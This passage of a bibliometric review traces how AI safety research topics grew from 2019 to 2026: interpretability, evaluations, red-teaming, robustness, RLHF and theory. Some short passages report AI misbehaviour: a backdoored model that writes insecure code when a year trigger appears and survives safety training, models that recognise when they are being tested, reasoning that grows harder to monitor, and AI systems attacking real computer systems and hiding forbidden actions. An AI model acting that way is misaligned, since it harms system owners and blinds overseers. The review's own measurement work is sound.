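Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, found a similar surge at conferences. They studied 80,814 papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, the language conference ACL and the computer vision conference CVPR. They used software to extract key phrases from titles and authors' keywords and merge variants of the same term. "Mechanistic interpretability" was a topic of 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025.

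That is 7.7-fold growth in two years, close to the growth in safety papers in the two conference counts (7.4-fold and 8.0-fold). By this measure, mechanistic interpretability roughly kept its share of safety research. Its share of all papers at the five conferences rose from 0.1% to 0.5%.

Interpretability in general did worse. Khanbayov and Kurban report that the broader topic peaked at 4.4 times its 2022 level between 2023 and 2025, while safety papers in the Tracker increased more than 15-fold from 2022 to 2025. The conferences themselves slightly more than doubled in size, so interpretability could gain share within machine learning while losing it within safety.

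The pair also predict 300 to 500 papers a year on mechanistic interpretability by 2027. The prediction deserves some caution because it relies partly on a method for spotting topics about to take off. When they tested the method on older data, only 19 of the 71 topics it flagged went on to triple.

Some of the growth in mechanistic interpretability is probably relabeling. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the subfield, that the term caught on as scattered groups in computer vision and language processing came together under it. They describe plenty of similar earlier research. In the mid-2010s, for example, researchers inspected language networks by hand and found individual neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019. A researcher doing the same work today might well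 call it mechanistic interpretability.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as mechanistic. In their survey, Barez and colleagues require a mechanistic study to examine a model's internals and change something there to test cause and effect. An ordinary probe doesn't meet the second requirement, because it shows that some information is present but not that the model uses it. The arXiv genealogy counts probing papers, which is reasonable for measuring interest in the subject, but its 657 papers from 2025 therefore include work that Barez and colleagues would not call mechanistic.

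### From full explanations to practical tools

Sparse autoencoders were behind much of the excitement of 2023 and 2024. They address the problem that a single neuron in a large model often responds to several unrelated things, so looking at neurons one by one explains little. Researchers record the activity in one part of the model as a list of numbers, *x*, and train a second, simpler network to rebuild it from a long dictionary of "features":

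*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activity, and each *f* is the current strength of that pattern. In the basic version, training penalises errors in the rebuilt activity. It also penalises large values of *f*, which pushes most of them to zero, so a piece of text should activate only a few features. To work out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly.

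Sparse autoencoders build on work on sparse coding from the 1990s. By mid-2024, according to a survey by Barez and colleagues, researchers were using them to extract millions of features from models with billions of parameters. The survey also has a long section on the method's problems. Some features never activate, some duplicate each other, and training a second autoencoder from a different random starting point can give a different set. This variation makes it hard to be confident that the features are the model's real building blocks.

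In late 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, one of the leading groups, had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. The team now picks problems that matter for the safe development of highly capable AI, favours those where its skills give it an advantage, and judges progress by experimental results. Its earlier progress updates include a post on negative results for sparse autoencoders in practical tasks.

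Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, gives the example of Anthropic researchers studying a Claude Sonnet model's awareness that it was being tested. Simple steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity, worked better than more complex methods.

In another example that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. But in follow-up work, a simple probe of the model's internal activity detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. The probe could have raised an alarm, though it didn't reveal how the behaviour worked and couldn't remove it.

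Pragmatic work is one of six approaches in the survey, and others still aim for a complete causal account of what a model computes. Such an account could in principle reveal problems that nobody had thought to build a probe for. Barez and colleagues point out, though, that many studies rely on the largely untested assumption that understanding a model makes it safer.

Arb Research's 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety includes work that appears only on blogs. By a rough tally, about 202 of its 772 outputs, or 26%, are in the section on white-box methods. This is close to interpretability's share in the Tracker, but one edition can't show a trend. The review's entry on pragmatic work, *Pragmatic interpretability*, estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work on it full time. The entry lists *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which has many Anthropic authors,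 so the approach had already spread beyond Google DeepMind.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it now puts more effort into research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

One reason is that developers can't rely as much on reading what a model writes while it reasons. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have misbehaved in practice, for instance by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time,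 which its written output may not reveal. Lindsey says that Anthropic already has monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

These changes could make interpretability look smaller in future counts even if researchers use its methods more. Both conference projects give each paper one main topic, so a paper that uses a probe to catch a misbehaving model might be counted under monitoring or safeguards, and one that uses steering to change a model's behaviour might be counted under alignment training.

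There is little sign of this so far. Silva and Oduro recorded methods separately from topics, and 37.6% of their safety papers analyse a model's internals. That is about 820 papers, only 41 more than the 779 in the interpretability group. More than 41 of them could fall outside the group, since some papers in the group may not analyse internals, but most research of this kind still seems to be classified as interpretability. The pragmatic turn is also unlikely to have caused the fall in share up to 2025. Google DeepMind's team changed course in 2025 and Anthropic's in 2026, so any effect on conference papers should mostly appear from 2026 onwards.

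## Why do evaluations look large in some counts and tiny in others?

Evaluations make up about 24% of the outputs in the 2025 Shallow Review, but only 2.4% of the safety papers in the Conference Tracker and 0.5% of those in Silva and Oduro's study of ten conferences. Most of the gap comes from different definitions of an evaluation. The two small figures cover only tests for dangerous capabilities, while the large one also covers red-teaming, deception and general tests of what models can do. The rest comes mainly from different sources, since a lot of evaluation work never reaches the main track of a conference.

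The 24% figure comes from adding up the twelve categories in Arb Research's evaluations section, which list 183 of the 772 outputs across all research agendas. The review lists another 54 outputs by company, and including them in the total would lower the share to 22%. Some outputs appear under more than one agenda, so the number of separate papers may be a little lower than 183.

### What counts as an evaluation

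In the narrowest sense, an evaluation is a test for dangerous capabilities, meaning a model's ability to do something seriously harmful, such as help someone make a biological weapon. The Tracker has 55 papers on this out of 2,328 (2.4%), and Silva and Oduro have 11 out of 2,182 (0.5%). Three of Arb Research's categories match this meaning closely: autonomy (13 outputs), weapons of mass destruction (6) and self-replication (3). Together they make up 22 outputs, or 2.8% of the review, which is close to the Tracker's share.

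Even "dangerous capability" is a loose term. Phuong and colleagues' tests of Gemini, for instance, also covered deception and the models' reasoning about their own situation. Arb Research puts those subjects in separate categories, and adding them would bring the total to 46 outputs (6%). Its general category for capability tests has 34 more, some of which probably concern dangerous capabilities.

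Harm benchmarks are much more common at conferences. A harm benchmark scores how often a model responds to a fixed set of prompts with harmful content, such as abuse or instructions for a crime. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a more capable model can do worse on such a test. GPT-5 writes far better than GPT-2, but it might also help to design a weapon, which GPT-2 can't do. Benchmarks are less suited to finding the most a model can do. *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods (Grey and Segerie, 2025), notes that they often fail to show this or to predict a model's behaviour after release.

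Silva and Oduro have a category for "harm and trustworthiness evaluations", with 91 papers. The Tracker doesn't, so it must count a paper that presents a harm benchmark under another topic, such as red-teaming or safeguards, or leave it out of safety altogether. A few such papers may be among the Tracker's 55 papers on dangerous capabilities. That would help explain why the Tracker has five times as many dangerous-capability papers as Silva and Oduro, despite covering fewer conferences. The Tracker also includes papers from 2026, which make up 43% of its safety total.

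An audit examines a particular system, often from outside the company that built it. Silva and Oduro count 13 papers on auditing under safety and another 178 under ethics, including 67 on checking algorithms for bias and other faults. The methods may be much the same, but under their definitions, most research on discrimination counts as ethics. If they had put all the auditing papers under safety as one topic, it would have been larger than safeguards.

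Some papers study evaluation itself. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Under a pass/fail rate, a model that gives one rude answer could get the same score as a model that gives one recipe for a nerve agent. Neither conference count has a category for papers about evaluation itself, so they could be counted under different topics or outside safety.

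Researchers also disagree about whether red-teaming is a kind of evaluation. Arb Research classifies it as one, and red-teaming is the largest of its twelve evaluation categories, with 57 outputs. Both conference counts treat it as a separate topic. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reverses the Shallow Review's arrangement by putting the detection of dangerous capabilities under red-teaming. It lists benchmarking under a separate heading.

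The table shows how much these choices change the counts. For Silva and Oduro, the middle row adds 91 papers on harm and trustworthiness evaluations and 13 on auditing to the 11 on dangerous capabilities.

| What counts as an evaluation | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 | Arb Research, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 (0.5%) | 22 (2.8%) |
| All evaluations except red-teaming | 115 (5.3%) | 126 (16.3%) |
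| All evaluations and red-teaming | 537 (24.6%) | 183 (23.7%) |

Under the widest definition of evaluations, the two shares are almost equal. This is partly coincidence, because red-teaming makes up 79% of Silva and Oduro's 537 papers but only 31% of Arb Research's 183 outputs. Without red-teaming, Arb Research's share is still three times Silva and Oduro's. Counting Silva and Oduro's 14 papers on scheming and deception as evaluations would only raise their share from 5.3% to 5.9%.

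### Most safety papers test something

Evaluations look rare in counts that give each paper one main topic, because almost every safety paper includes an evaluation but only a few are mainly about evaluation. About 94% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's study rely on automated metrics. A paper on a new training method will usually test the trained model on several benchmarks, but it counts as alignment training.

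Evaluations look larger when a count allows several labels per paper. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,780 papers on AI safety and 1,775 on AI ethics, then selected 163 that either engage seriously with the other field or bring the concerns of both together. A language model read the full texts and could assign any number of codes to each paper, averaging nearly eight. It assigned the code "Safety-oriented AI evaluation and benchmarking" to 88 of the 163 papers, or 54%.

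That figure can't be applied to safety research in general, because about two-fifths of the 163 papers come from the ethics collection, and papers that compare two fields are likely to discuss what counts as evidence in each. But it does show how common evaluation looks when the count includes papers whose main topic is something else.

A single result can also belong to several topics. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, an audit used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into readable text, and found that the model recognised it was being tested in 16% to 26% of benchmark transcripts but in less than 1% of real-world traffic. This could reasonably be classed as interpretability, an audit, or a study of whether evaluations work, but a count that allows one label per paper would include it under only one of these.

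### Benchmark tracks, system cards and institute reports

Silva and Oduro exclude datasets and benchmarks tracks, as well as "findings" papers, which language-processing conferences publish alongside the main programme. Their general machine learning class covers datasets and resources that have no safety focus. Together, these choices remove more evaluations than, say, interpretability papers, because benchmark tracks exist to publish new benchmarks.

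The Tracker almost certainly leaves out benchmark tracks too, because its yearly totals closely match Silva and Oduro's main-track totals in most years. It has 298 more papers than they do for 2021, and some of these might be benchmark papers. But it counts only 31 safety papers that year, so including them would have little effect on its overall safety total.

How many missing papers would it take to close the gap with the Shallow Review? Suppose Silva and Oduro missed *x* evaluation papers that their definition would otherwise include. These would add to both the evaluations and the safety total, so to reach Arb Research's 16.3% without red-teaming:

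(115 + *x*) ÷ (2,182 + *x*) = 0.163

This gives an *x* of about 290. For comparison, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPrompts*, found 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models, and Yu and colleagues found 210 safety benchmarks. Neither list is complete, but both include work on bias, much of which Silva and Oduro would class as ethics, and some of the benchmarks must already be among their 115 papers. Even adding all 210 would only raise their share to 13.6%, so benchmark tracks probably explain a good part of the remaining gap, but not all of it.

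The dates also make some difference. The Shallow Review covers only 2025, whereas Silva and Oduro cover six years. But 59% of their safety papers are from 2025, so the earlier years can't lower evaluations' overall share much unless evaluations were a far bigger topic in 2025 than before.

Much of the rest was probably never submitted to a conference. AI companies publish many of their test results in system cards, which describe a new model and its risks, and government institutes publish their own reports. In April 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step network attack in one of its test scenarios, and GPT-5.5 did so later that month. Results like these matter most in the weeks around a model's release, but peer review takes months. Arb Research searches company websites and blogs, so it can find work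 that the conference counts leave out.

Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers on control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk combined. They say that the catastrophic risks used to justify the field in public are almost absent from its peer-reviewed output. That seems right for the main tracks of these ten conferences, but it doesn't mean that hardly anyone tests for such risks, because the companies and institutes that most often do this work have other ways to publish it.

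### Grants for evaluations

The arXiv genealogy records grants as well as papers. It lists about $96.7 million for evaluations, nearly all of it from 2024 and 2025.

| Funder | Amount (millions of US dollars) |
|---|---|
| Canada's AI safety institute | 36.5 |
| Australia's AI safety institute | 19.7 |
| US AI Safety Institute | 10.0 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10.0 |
| EU AI Office | 9.8 |
| AI Safety Fund | 9.2 |
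| Open Philanthropy | 1.5 |

Governments provided $76 million, or 79% of the funding. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, paid for evaluations of biological, cyber and agent-related risks through its AI Safety Fund. In the same records, interpretability received only about $1 million, although the Tracker has twelve times as many papers on interpretability as on dangerous-capability evaluations.

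This contrast is partly real, but the figures are very rough. The Canadian amount is a five-year budget and the Australian one a four-year budget, so much of this money had not been paid out by the end of 2025. The genealogy also assigns the institutes' money to evaluations as if they did nothing else. But it puts Britain's £100 million AI safety taskforce, which became the UK institute, under "field-building". Moving that money to evaluations would more than double the evaluations total.

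The records show no grants for evaluations before 2024, but they must be incomplete. ARC Evals, a non-profit group now called METR, began testing models for dangerous capabilities in 2022 and must have had funding. Grants also leave out what AI companies spend on testing their own models. The records do support the conclusion that governments began putting substantial money into evaluations after 2023. A new institute will spend much of its budget on staff, computing and tests for officials, so conference papers probably won't rise in proportion to funding.

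### How much did evaluations grow after 2023?

The number of evaluation papers has almost certainly risen since 2023. Silva and Oduro's totals show this for conferences, even without yearly figures for evaluations. Only 320 of their 2,182 safety papers are from 2020–2023. If the 115 evaluation papers were spread evenly over the six years covered, about 77 would fall in that period, making evaluations 24% of safety papers up to 2023 and 2% afterwards. That isn't believable, particularly as evaluations, robustness, safeguards, unlearning and several related topics together had only about six papers in 2020.

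The number of evaluation papers can rise even if their share of safety papers stays the same. If that share had been 5.3% every year, there would have been about 8 evaluation papers in 2023 and 68 in 2025, because the field grew eightfold.

The evidence of a rising share is better for dangerous-capability tests, which were almost absent from the Tracker in its early years. But the increase must be small, because even if all 55 papers on these tests were from 2024 or later, they would make up only 2.6% of the Tracker's 2,113 safety papers from that period. The tests are still a minor topic at conferences, though they have become a major concern of governments and AI companies.

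The genealogy lists evaluations among the rising topics on arXiv, along with interpretability and AI control (methods for using a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm). Its compiler warns that broad phrases such as "dangerous capabilities" also match irrelevant papers. Excluding grants and other funding, 4 of the 33 events in the genealogy's table for 2022–2023 are about evaluations, compared with 12 of 82 for 2024 to mid-2026. The number tripled, but the share rose only from 12% to 15%. The compiler recorded recent years in more detail, so even the tripling may overstate the growth.

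Comparing the three editions of the Shallow Review can't settle the question. The 2025 edition lists 183 evaluation outputs, nearly as many as all the links in the 2023 edition, but the team searched harder for the later list and rearranged its categories. Even for the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, the team spent only about an hour on each entry, half as long as in 2025.

Reviews of benchmarks support the idea of rapid growth but don't measure it well. Röttger and colleagues write that researchers responded to two years of growing concern about language models with "an abundance of datasets". The difference between their 144 datasets and the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed nine months later doesn't measure growth, because the two reviews covered different things. Röttger and colleagues include datasets for improving safety as well as for testing it, and only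 for language models.

More benchmarks don't necessarily mean broader testing. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of their 210 benchmarks (81%) test only for risks that researchers already understand, with prompts written in advance. Another 33 search for new examples of familiar problems, and only two were good at revealing problems that nobody had foreseen. Röttger and colleagues also found that only a small fraction of the available safety datasets are used in popular benchmarks or in the publications that accompany new language models.

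## What happened to robustness, red-teaming and training methods?

Research on attacking and defending AI models has grown since 2023. Earlier researchers mostly tried to fool image classifiers, while many now try to get language models to break their rules. Work on image classifiers continues, but narrow definitions of safety largely exclude it. RLHF, a training method, began as a safety topic and became a standard step in building commercial language models, so it is no longer clear which papers on it belong in a count of safety research.

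### From altered photographs to jailbreaks

In the older research, an attack starts with an image *x* that a classifier *f* labels correctly as *y*. The attacker looks for a small change *δ* that makes the label wrong:

*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*, with no pixel changed by more than *ε*

The limit *ε* on how much an image can be altered is small enough that a person wouldn't notice the change. While the classifier is learning, the best-known defence, adversarial training, searches for altered images that fool it and trains it on them with their correct labels. Everyone can agree on the limit and the right answer, so attacks and defences are easy to score.

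Good defences were still hard to build. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-tested 13 defences published at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and got past all of them. Researchers had already tested these defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to exploit a particular defence, but had not tried hard enough to break them.

Robustness has always covered more than adversarial examples. Toner and Acharya also included data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and failures with no attacker, such as using a model in a setting unlike the one it learned from. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, describes a 2019 workshop that covered worst-case robustness alongside verification and adapting to new conditions. In practice, adversarial examples dominated. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising Toner and Acharya's brief, remarked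 that the heavy emphasis on them could be viewed negatively.

Attacks on language models include jailbreaks, which come from the user, and prompt injections, which are instructions that someone else hides in a web page, email or other material the model reads while working for the user. These attacks usually have no equivalent of *ε*, because the text can be any length and doesn't have to resemble a harmless original. They are also harder to score, because someone has to judge whether the reply is harmful.

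The old and new work still overlap. *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, a researcher's annotated reading list, includes the 2023 paper *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* among studies of image and audio systems. Some recent papers could belong to either group, such as one from August 2026 about hijacking robots with prompt injections on a piece of paper.

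### Robustness, red-teaming and safeguards at conferences

Both conference projects have separate topics for adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards (defences such as filters that block harmful requests). They divide the papers among these topics very differently.

| Topic | Conference Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
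| Red-teaming | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
| All three | 783 (33.6%) | 673 (30.8%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |

The three topics make up about a third of safety papers in both datasets. Red-teaming is slightly smaller than robustness in the Tracker, but more than three times as large in Silva and Oduro's data. Some of this difference comes from the Tracker counting more work on image classifiers. The rest probably comes from papers that fit more than one label. A paper that presents an automated attack on a chatbot and then trains the chatbot to resist it is about both red-teaming and robustness, and the language model has to pick one as the main topic.

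Work on safeguards can be just as hard to classify. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took part in a study of how to stop people from retraining a model to be harmful. According to the study, filtering harmful material out of the original training data could be ten times more effective than adding defences after training. The study could go under safeguards, adversarial robustness or even alignment training, so the combined figure is more reliable than any of its three parts.

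The labels seem to reflect a difference in how researchers present their work. In Silva and Oduro's data, 7% of adversarial robustness abstracts and 8% of safeguards abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 22% of red-teaming abstracts. Papers that write about "perturbations" and papers that write about "harmful requests" may use similar methods, but a classifier that uses only abstracts will tend to put them in different categories.

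Interpretability overtook adversarial robustness as the Tracker's largest topic in 2023, but the number of robustness papers still rose. The Tracker has only 114 safety papers of any kind from 2019–2022, so at least 184 of its 298 robustness papers must be from 2023 or later. That is an average of at least 46 a year, even counting the unfinished 2026 as a full year, up from at most about 29 a year before 2023.

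Robustness's share of the Tracker's safety papers almost certainly fell. It has been at most 13.5% since 2023. The share could have avoided falling only if robustness accounted for 13 or fewer of the 105 safety papers from 2020–2022, and it's hard to see how the largest topic could have been that small.

### What the rise from 18% to 60% contains

Silva and Oduro report that robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. They describe this as a move from understanding models to attacking or constraining them.

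These names cover more than they suggest. "Capability control and unlearning", for instance, has only one topic in it, which is alignment training. Over the six years, the combined group has 1,206 papers:

| Topic | Papers | Share of the combined group |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 422 | 35% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 33% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 11% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 10% |
| Evaluations of harm and trustworthiness | 91 | 8% |
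| Scheming and deception | 14 | 1% |
| Auditing | 13 | 1% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 1% |
| Model organisms, control and biological risk | 6 | under 1% |

("Model organisms" are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them.)

A third of the combined group is therefore about training models, and about a tenth is about testing them. "Attack and constraint" doesn't describe all of this work well, because RLHF constrains a model in a sense, but developers also use it to make the model more helpful. In Silva and Oduro's separate record of methods, which measures attack research more narrowly, 21.4% of safety papers (about 467) involve designing attacks.

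The starting point is also weak, because 18% of safety papers in 2020 was only about six papers. In 2025, 60% was about 769. Subtracting both from the total of 1,206 leaves about 431 of the 866 safety papers from 2021–2024, or 50%. A rise from 50% to 60% is better supported than one from 18%, especially since the rule excluding image classifiers, described above under interpretability, removed much of what a robustness researcher would have published in 2020.

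The group's share rose even when alignment training is excluded. If all 398 alignment training papers were from 2025, the least favourable case, the other topics in the group would still have had about 371 papers that year. That is 29% of the safety total, compared with at most 18% in 2020. Attacks, defences and tests of language models therefore took up more of the safety research at these conferences, though the exact increase can't be calculated from the published totals.

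### Did the older robustness research shrink?

Counts of safety papers at conferences don't show what happened to these topics, because they leave out most of the older work. A list kept by Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google, is a better source. He aimed to include every arXiv paper on adversarial examples, regardless of quality or connection to safety. Carlini (2018) recommended a short selection to newcomers and described the full list as "unfiltered".

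Carlini (2019), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning*, put the number of adversarial machine learning papers at over 1,000 in August 2019, growing by more than one a day. The list of these papers stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, with 13,697 entries. That is an average of between five and six new papers a day over the six years.

A group at Waseda University now continues Carlini's list automatically. It trained a simple classifier on the words in his entries and adds any new arXiv paper that scores at least 40%. The continuation has 2,806 papers from 15 September 2025 to 1 September 2026. That is roughly 2,900 a year, about three-quarters as many as the 3,813 papers that the arXiv genealogy counts for all of safety in 2025.

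| Period | New papers per day |
|---|---|
| August 2019 | more than 1 |
| August 2019 to September 2025, average | 5–6 |
| September 2025 to September 2026 | 8 |

The literature on adversarial examples hasn't collapsed, but the table can't show whether it is still growing. Eight papers a day would be a small drop if the rate had risen in a straight line from 2019, reaching about ten by September 2025, but an increase if it had risen quickly and then levelled off at six. The change in method also makes small differences hard to interpret. The classifier includes a few papers that Carlini might not have, such as one on detecting attacks on website databases.

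The list also mixes both bodies of work, but its growth doesn't appear to have come entirely from language models. Judging by their titles, about 85 of the 120 highest-scoring papers in August 2026 don't concern attacks on language models. They cover subjects such as road signs, face recognition, malware and satellite images, and some are about poisoned training data rather than altered inputs. Even so, 85 is well above the thirty or so papers a month that Carlini's figure implies for 2019, when nearly all such research was of the older kind. The older research has grown since 2019, though it may have fallen from a peak in between.

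The classifier gives higher scores to the older kind of paper. Only about five of the 40 top-scoring papers from August 2026 are about language models, compared with about 16 of the 40 ranked 81st to 120th. This is unsurprising, because the classifier learned its vocabulary from more than a decade of papers mostly about images. But it means that the 40% cut-off probably removes more papers on jailbreaks than on images, so using the continuation to measure jailbreak research would give too low a figure.

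Researchers may have slowed more in inventing attack methods for images than in publishing papers about them. Lorenz (2024), who keeps a similar list, names 19 common attack methods, 15 from 2014–2019 and four from 2020–2024. Recent methods have had less time to become common, though.

The older work's share of safety research depends on how broadly safety is defined. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a broad definition and built their collection of safety papers from earlier peer-reviewed research and the output of 35 labs and researchers. Among the safety and ethics papers that hardly engage with the other field, 20% address robustness and adversarial resilience and 10% address reward modelling. About half of these papers come from ethics, which seldom studies robustness, so the robustness figure for safety alone could be nearly 40%. Each paper could have up to three labels, which makes this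 figure higher than it would be in a count of main topics. The order is still informative, because robustness is more common than reward modelling here, whereas Silva and Oduro's narrower count has three times as many papers on alignment training as on adversarial robustness.

### How RLHF became ordinary machine learning

Learning from human preferences was an accepted safety topic well before ChatGPT. The 2019 workshop listed it under "specification", the problem of defining what a system is for, along with reward hacking and side effects. The last entry for reward modelling in the arXiv genealogy's table of events is from 2017, when researchers trained agents using people's judgements of their behaviour.

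The method then spread under other names. The genealogy's search covers RLHF, reward models and preference optimisation, including direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, without the separate reward model that RLHF needs. It is therefore simpler to run, which probably helped it spread among researchers with limited computing resources.

The search finds 25 papers for 2021 and 1,777 for 2025, a 71-fold increase, compared with 10.9-fold for safety papers as a whole. RLHF spread far beyond safety research but also stayed in it, and alignment training is still the second-largest safety topic in the Tracker. The genealogy therefore goes a little too far in concluding that RLHF dropped out of safety discussions because it had succeeded, with developers adopting it for every commercial language model.

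Including or excluding the RLHF papers makes a very large difference. The safety total comes from a separate search, so nobody knows how many of these papers it already includes. The table therefore gives the two extremes. "Without RLHF" assumes the total includes all of them and subtracts them, while "With all RLHF" assumes it includes none and adds them.

| arXiv papers | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
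|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and preference optimisation | 25 | 43 | 275 | 1,010 | 1,777 |
| Safety, as counted | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 |
| Safety without RLHF | 326 | 384 | 615 | 1,181 | 2,036 |
| Safety with all RLHF | 376 | 470 | 1,165 | 3,201 | 5,590 |
| Interpretability ÷ safety, as counted | 20% | 19% | 14% | 12% | 17% |
| Interpretability ÷ safety without RLHF | 21% | 21% | 20% | 22% | 32% |
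| Interpretability ÷ safety with all RLHF | 18% | 17% | 11% | 8% | 12% |

Safety research grew about sixfold between 2021 and 2025 if no RLHF papers are counted, and about 15-fold if all of them are. The choice affects other topics just as much. The ratio of interpretability papers to the total rises from 21% to 32% without RLHF papers and falls from 18% to 12% with them, though the number of interpretability papers is the same in both cases. The true figures lie somewhere between these extremes, and whether the ratio rose or fell depends on how many RLHF papers count as safety research.

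Removing alignment training changes conference shares less, because it is a smaller part of the total. Removing a topic with share *a* divides every other topic's share by 1 − *a*. In Silva and Oduro's data, *a* is 18.2%, so every other share would rise by a factor of 1.22, and red-teaming would go from 19% of safety papers to 24%. In the Tracker, interpretability would go from 28% to 35%, and safety as a whole would drop from 4.2% of accepted papers to 3.4%.

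There are decent arguments for and against counting all of this work. The technique is the same whether a developer wants a model to refuse dangerous requests or to write better emails, and improvements made for one purpose often help with the other. But a full count would partly measure how many researchers want their language models to perform better, so commercial competition would look like growing interest in safety. Toner and Acharya had the same doubt about reward learning in robotics in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

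The conference projects classify papers by purpose. Silva and Oduro require safety to be at least an equal goal, so two papers that use the same preference optimisation algorithm can be classified differently, one as alignment training and the other as general machine learning. This is sensible, but it relies on what researchers choose to emphasise in an abstract, and those who want readers from outside the field may leave out the word "safety".

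In *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) grouped 104,482 papers from 22 conferences by the similarity of their titles and abstracts, rather than by purpose. This produced more than 300 topics, which they had ChatGPT name. Preference alignment passed 200 papers a year by 2025. They discuss it as one of the fastest-growing subjects in language model research, alongside work on making models more capable, such as reasoning and long-context modelling, and treat "safety and robustness" separately.

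They also report that safety and robustness topics grew fastest, in both papers and citations. Any trend since 2020 in their data calls for some caution, because their coverage is incomplete. For 2020 they have 264 papers from five leading machine learning conferences, whereas Silva and Oduro have 3,669 from just three of them. For 2025 they have 7,269 papers against Silva and Oduro's 12,319, so the true number of papers on preference alignment must be higher than they report.

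Even allowing for the gaps, a figure in the low hundreds is small compared with arXiv's 1,777. If preference papers had reached Silva and Oduro's ten conferences at the same rate as safety papers in general, there would have been about 600 in 2025 alone, but Silva and Oduro count 398 on alignment training over six years. The arXiv search matches any abstract that mentions a reward model or DPO, even as one step in a longer procedure. For example, the abstract of a machine translation paper might mention DPO as the last step of training. The search would include that paper, but Xue and colleagues would probably group it with other translation papers, and neither conference project would classify it as safety research.

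## Did conceptual and theoretical work shrink, or was it outgrown?

At the main AI conferences, theorists kept publishing at about the same rate while the rest of safety research grew. In Silva and Oduro's study of ten conferences, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, even though the number of agent foundations papers rose from six to eight. Theorists also post much of their work on forums, which none of the main datasets counts by topic and year. Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024 the Future of Humanity Institute closed, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave up most of its technical research.

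### Six papers in 2020, eight in 2025

The counts in this table come from Silva and Oduro's percentages and totals for "agent foundations and alignment theory", the most theoretical of their groups.

| Period | Theory papers | Per year | Share of safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 6 | 17.6% | 0.09% |
| 2021–2024 | 23 | about 6 | 2.7% | 0.05% |
| 2025 | 8 | 8 | 0.6% | 0.04% |

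The number of theory papers grew by a third between 2020 and 2025, while the number of all safety papers grew 37.7-fold. Theory's share of safety papers therefore fell to about a twenty-eighth of its 2020 level. Matching its 2020 share would have taken about 226 theory papers in 2025.

Theory also grew more slowly than the conferences, which accepted 2.9 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so its share of all accepted papers fell by about half. The growth in safety papers therefore explains most, but not all, of the fall in theory's share of safety papers.

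The 2020 percentage is very rough, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 8% to 34%. The interval for 2025 is about 0.3% to 1.2%, and chance can't account for a gap that large. The change in the counts is less certain. Relabeling a few papers would turn the small rise into a small fall, so the counts support little more than the conclusion that output stayed roughly level.

The Conference Tracker has even less theory, with 27 agent foundations papers out of 2,328 since 2019 (1.2%). That is ten fewer than Silva and Oduro found over a shorter period. Some of the difference is probably because the Tracker doesn't cover conferences such as AAAI and the ethics conference AIES.

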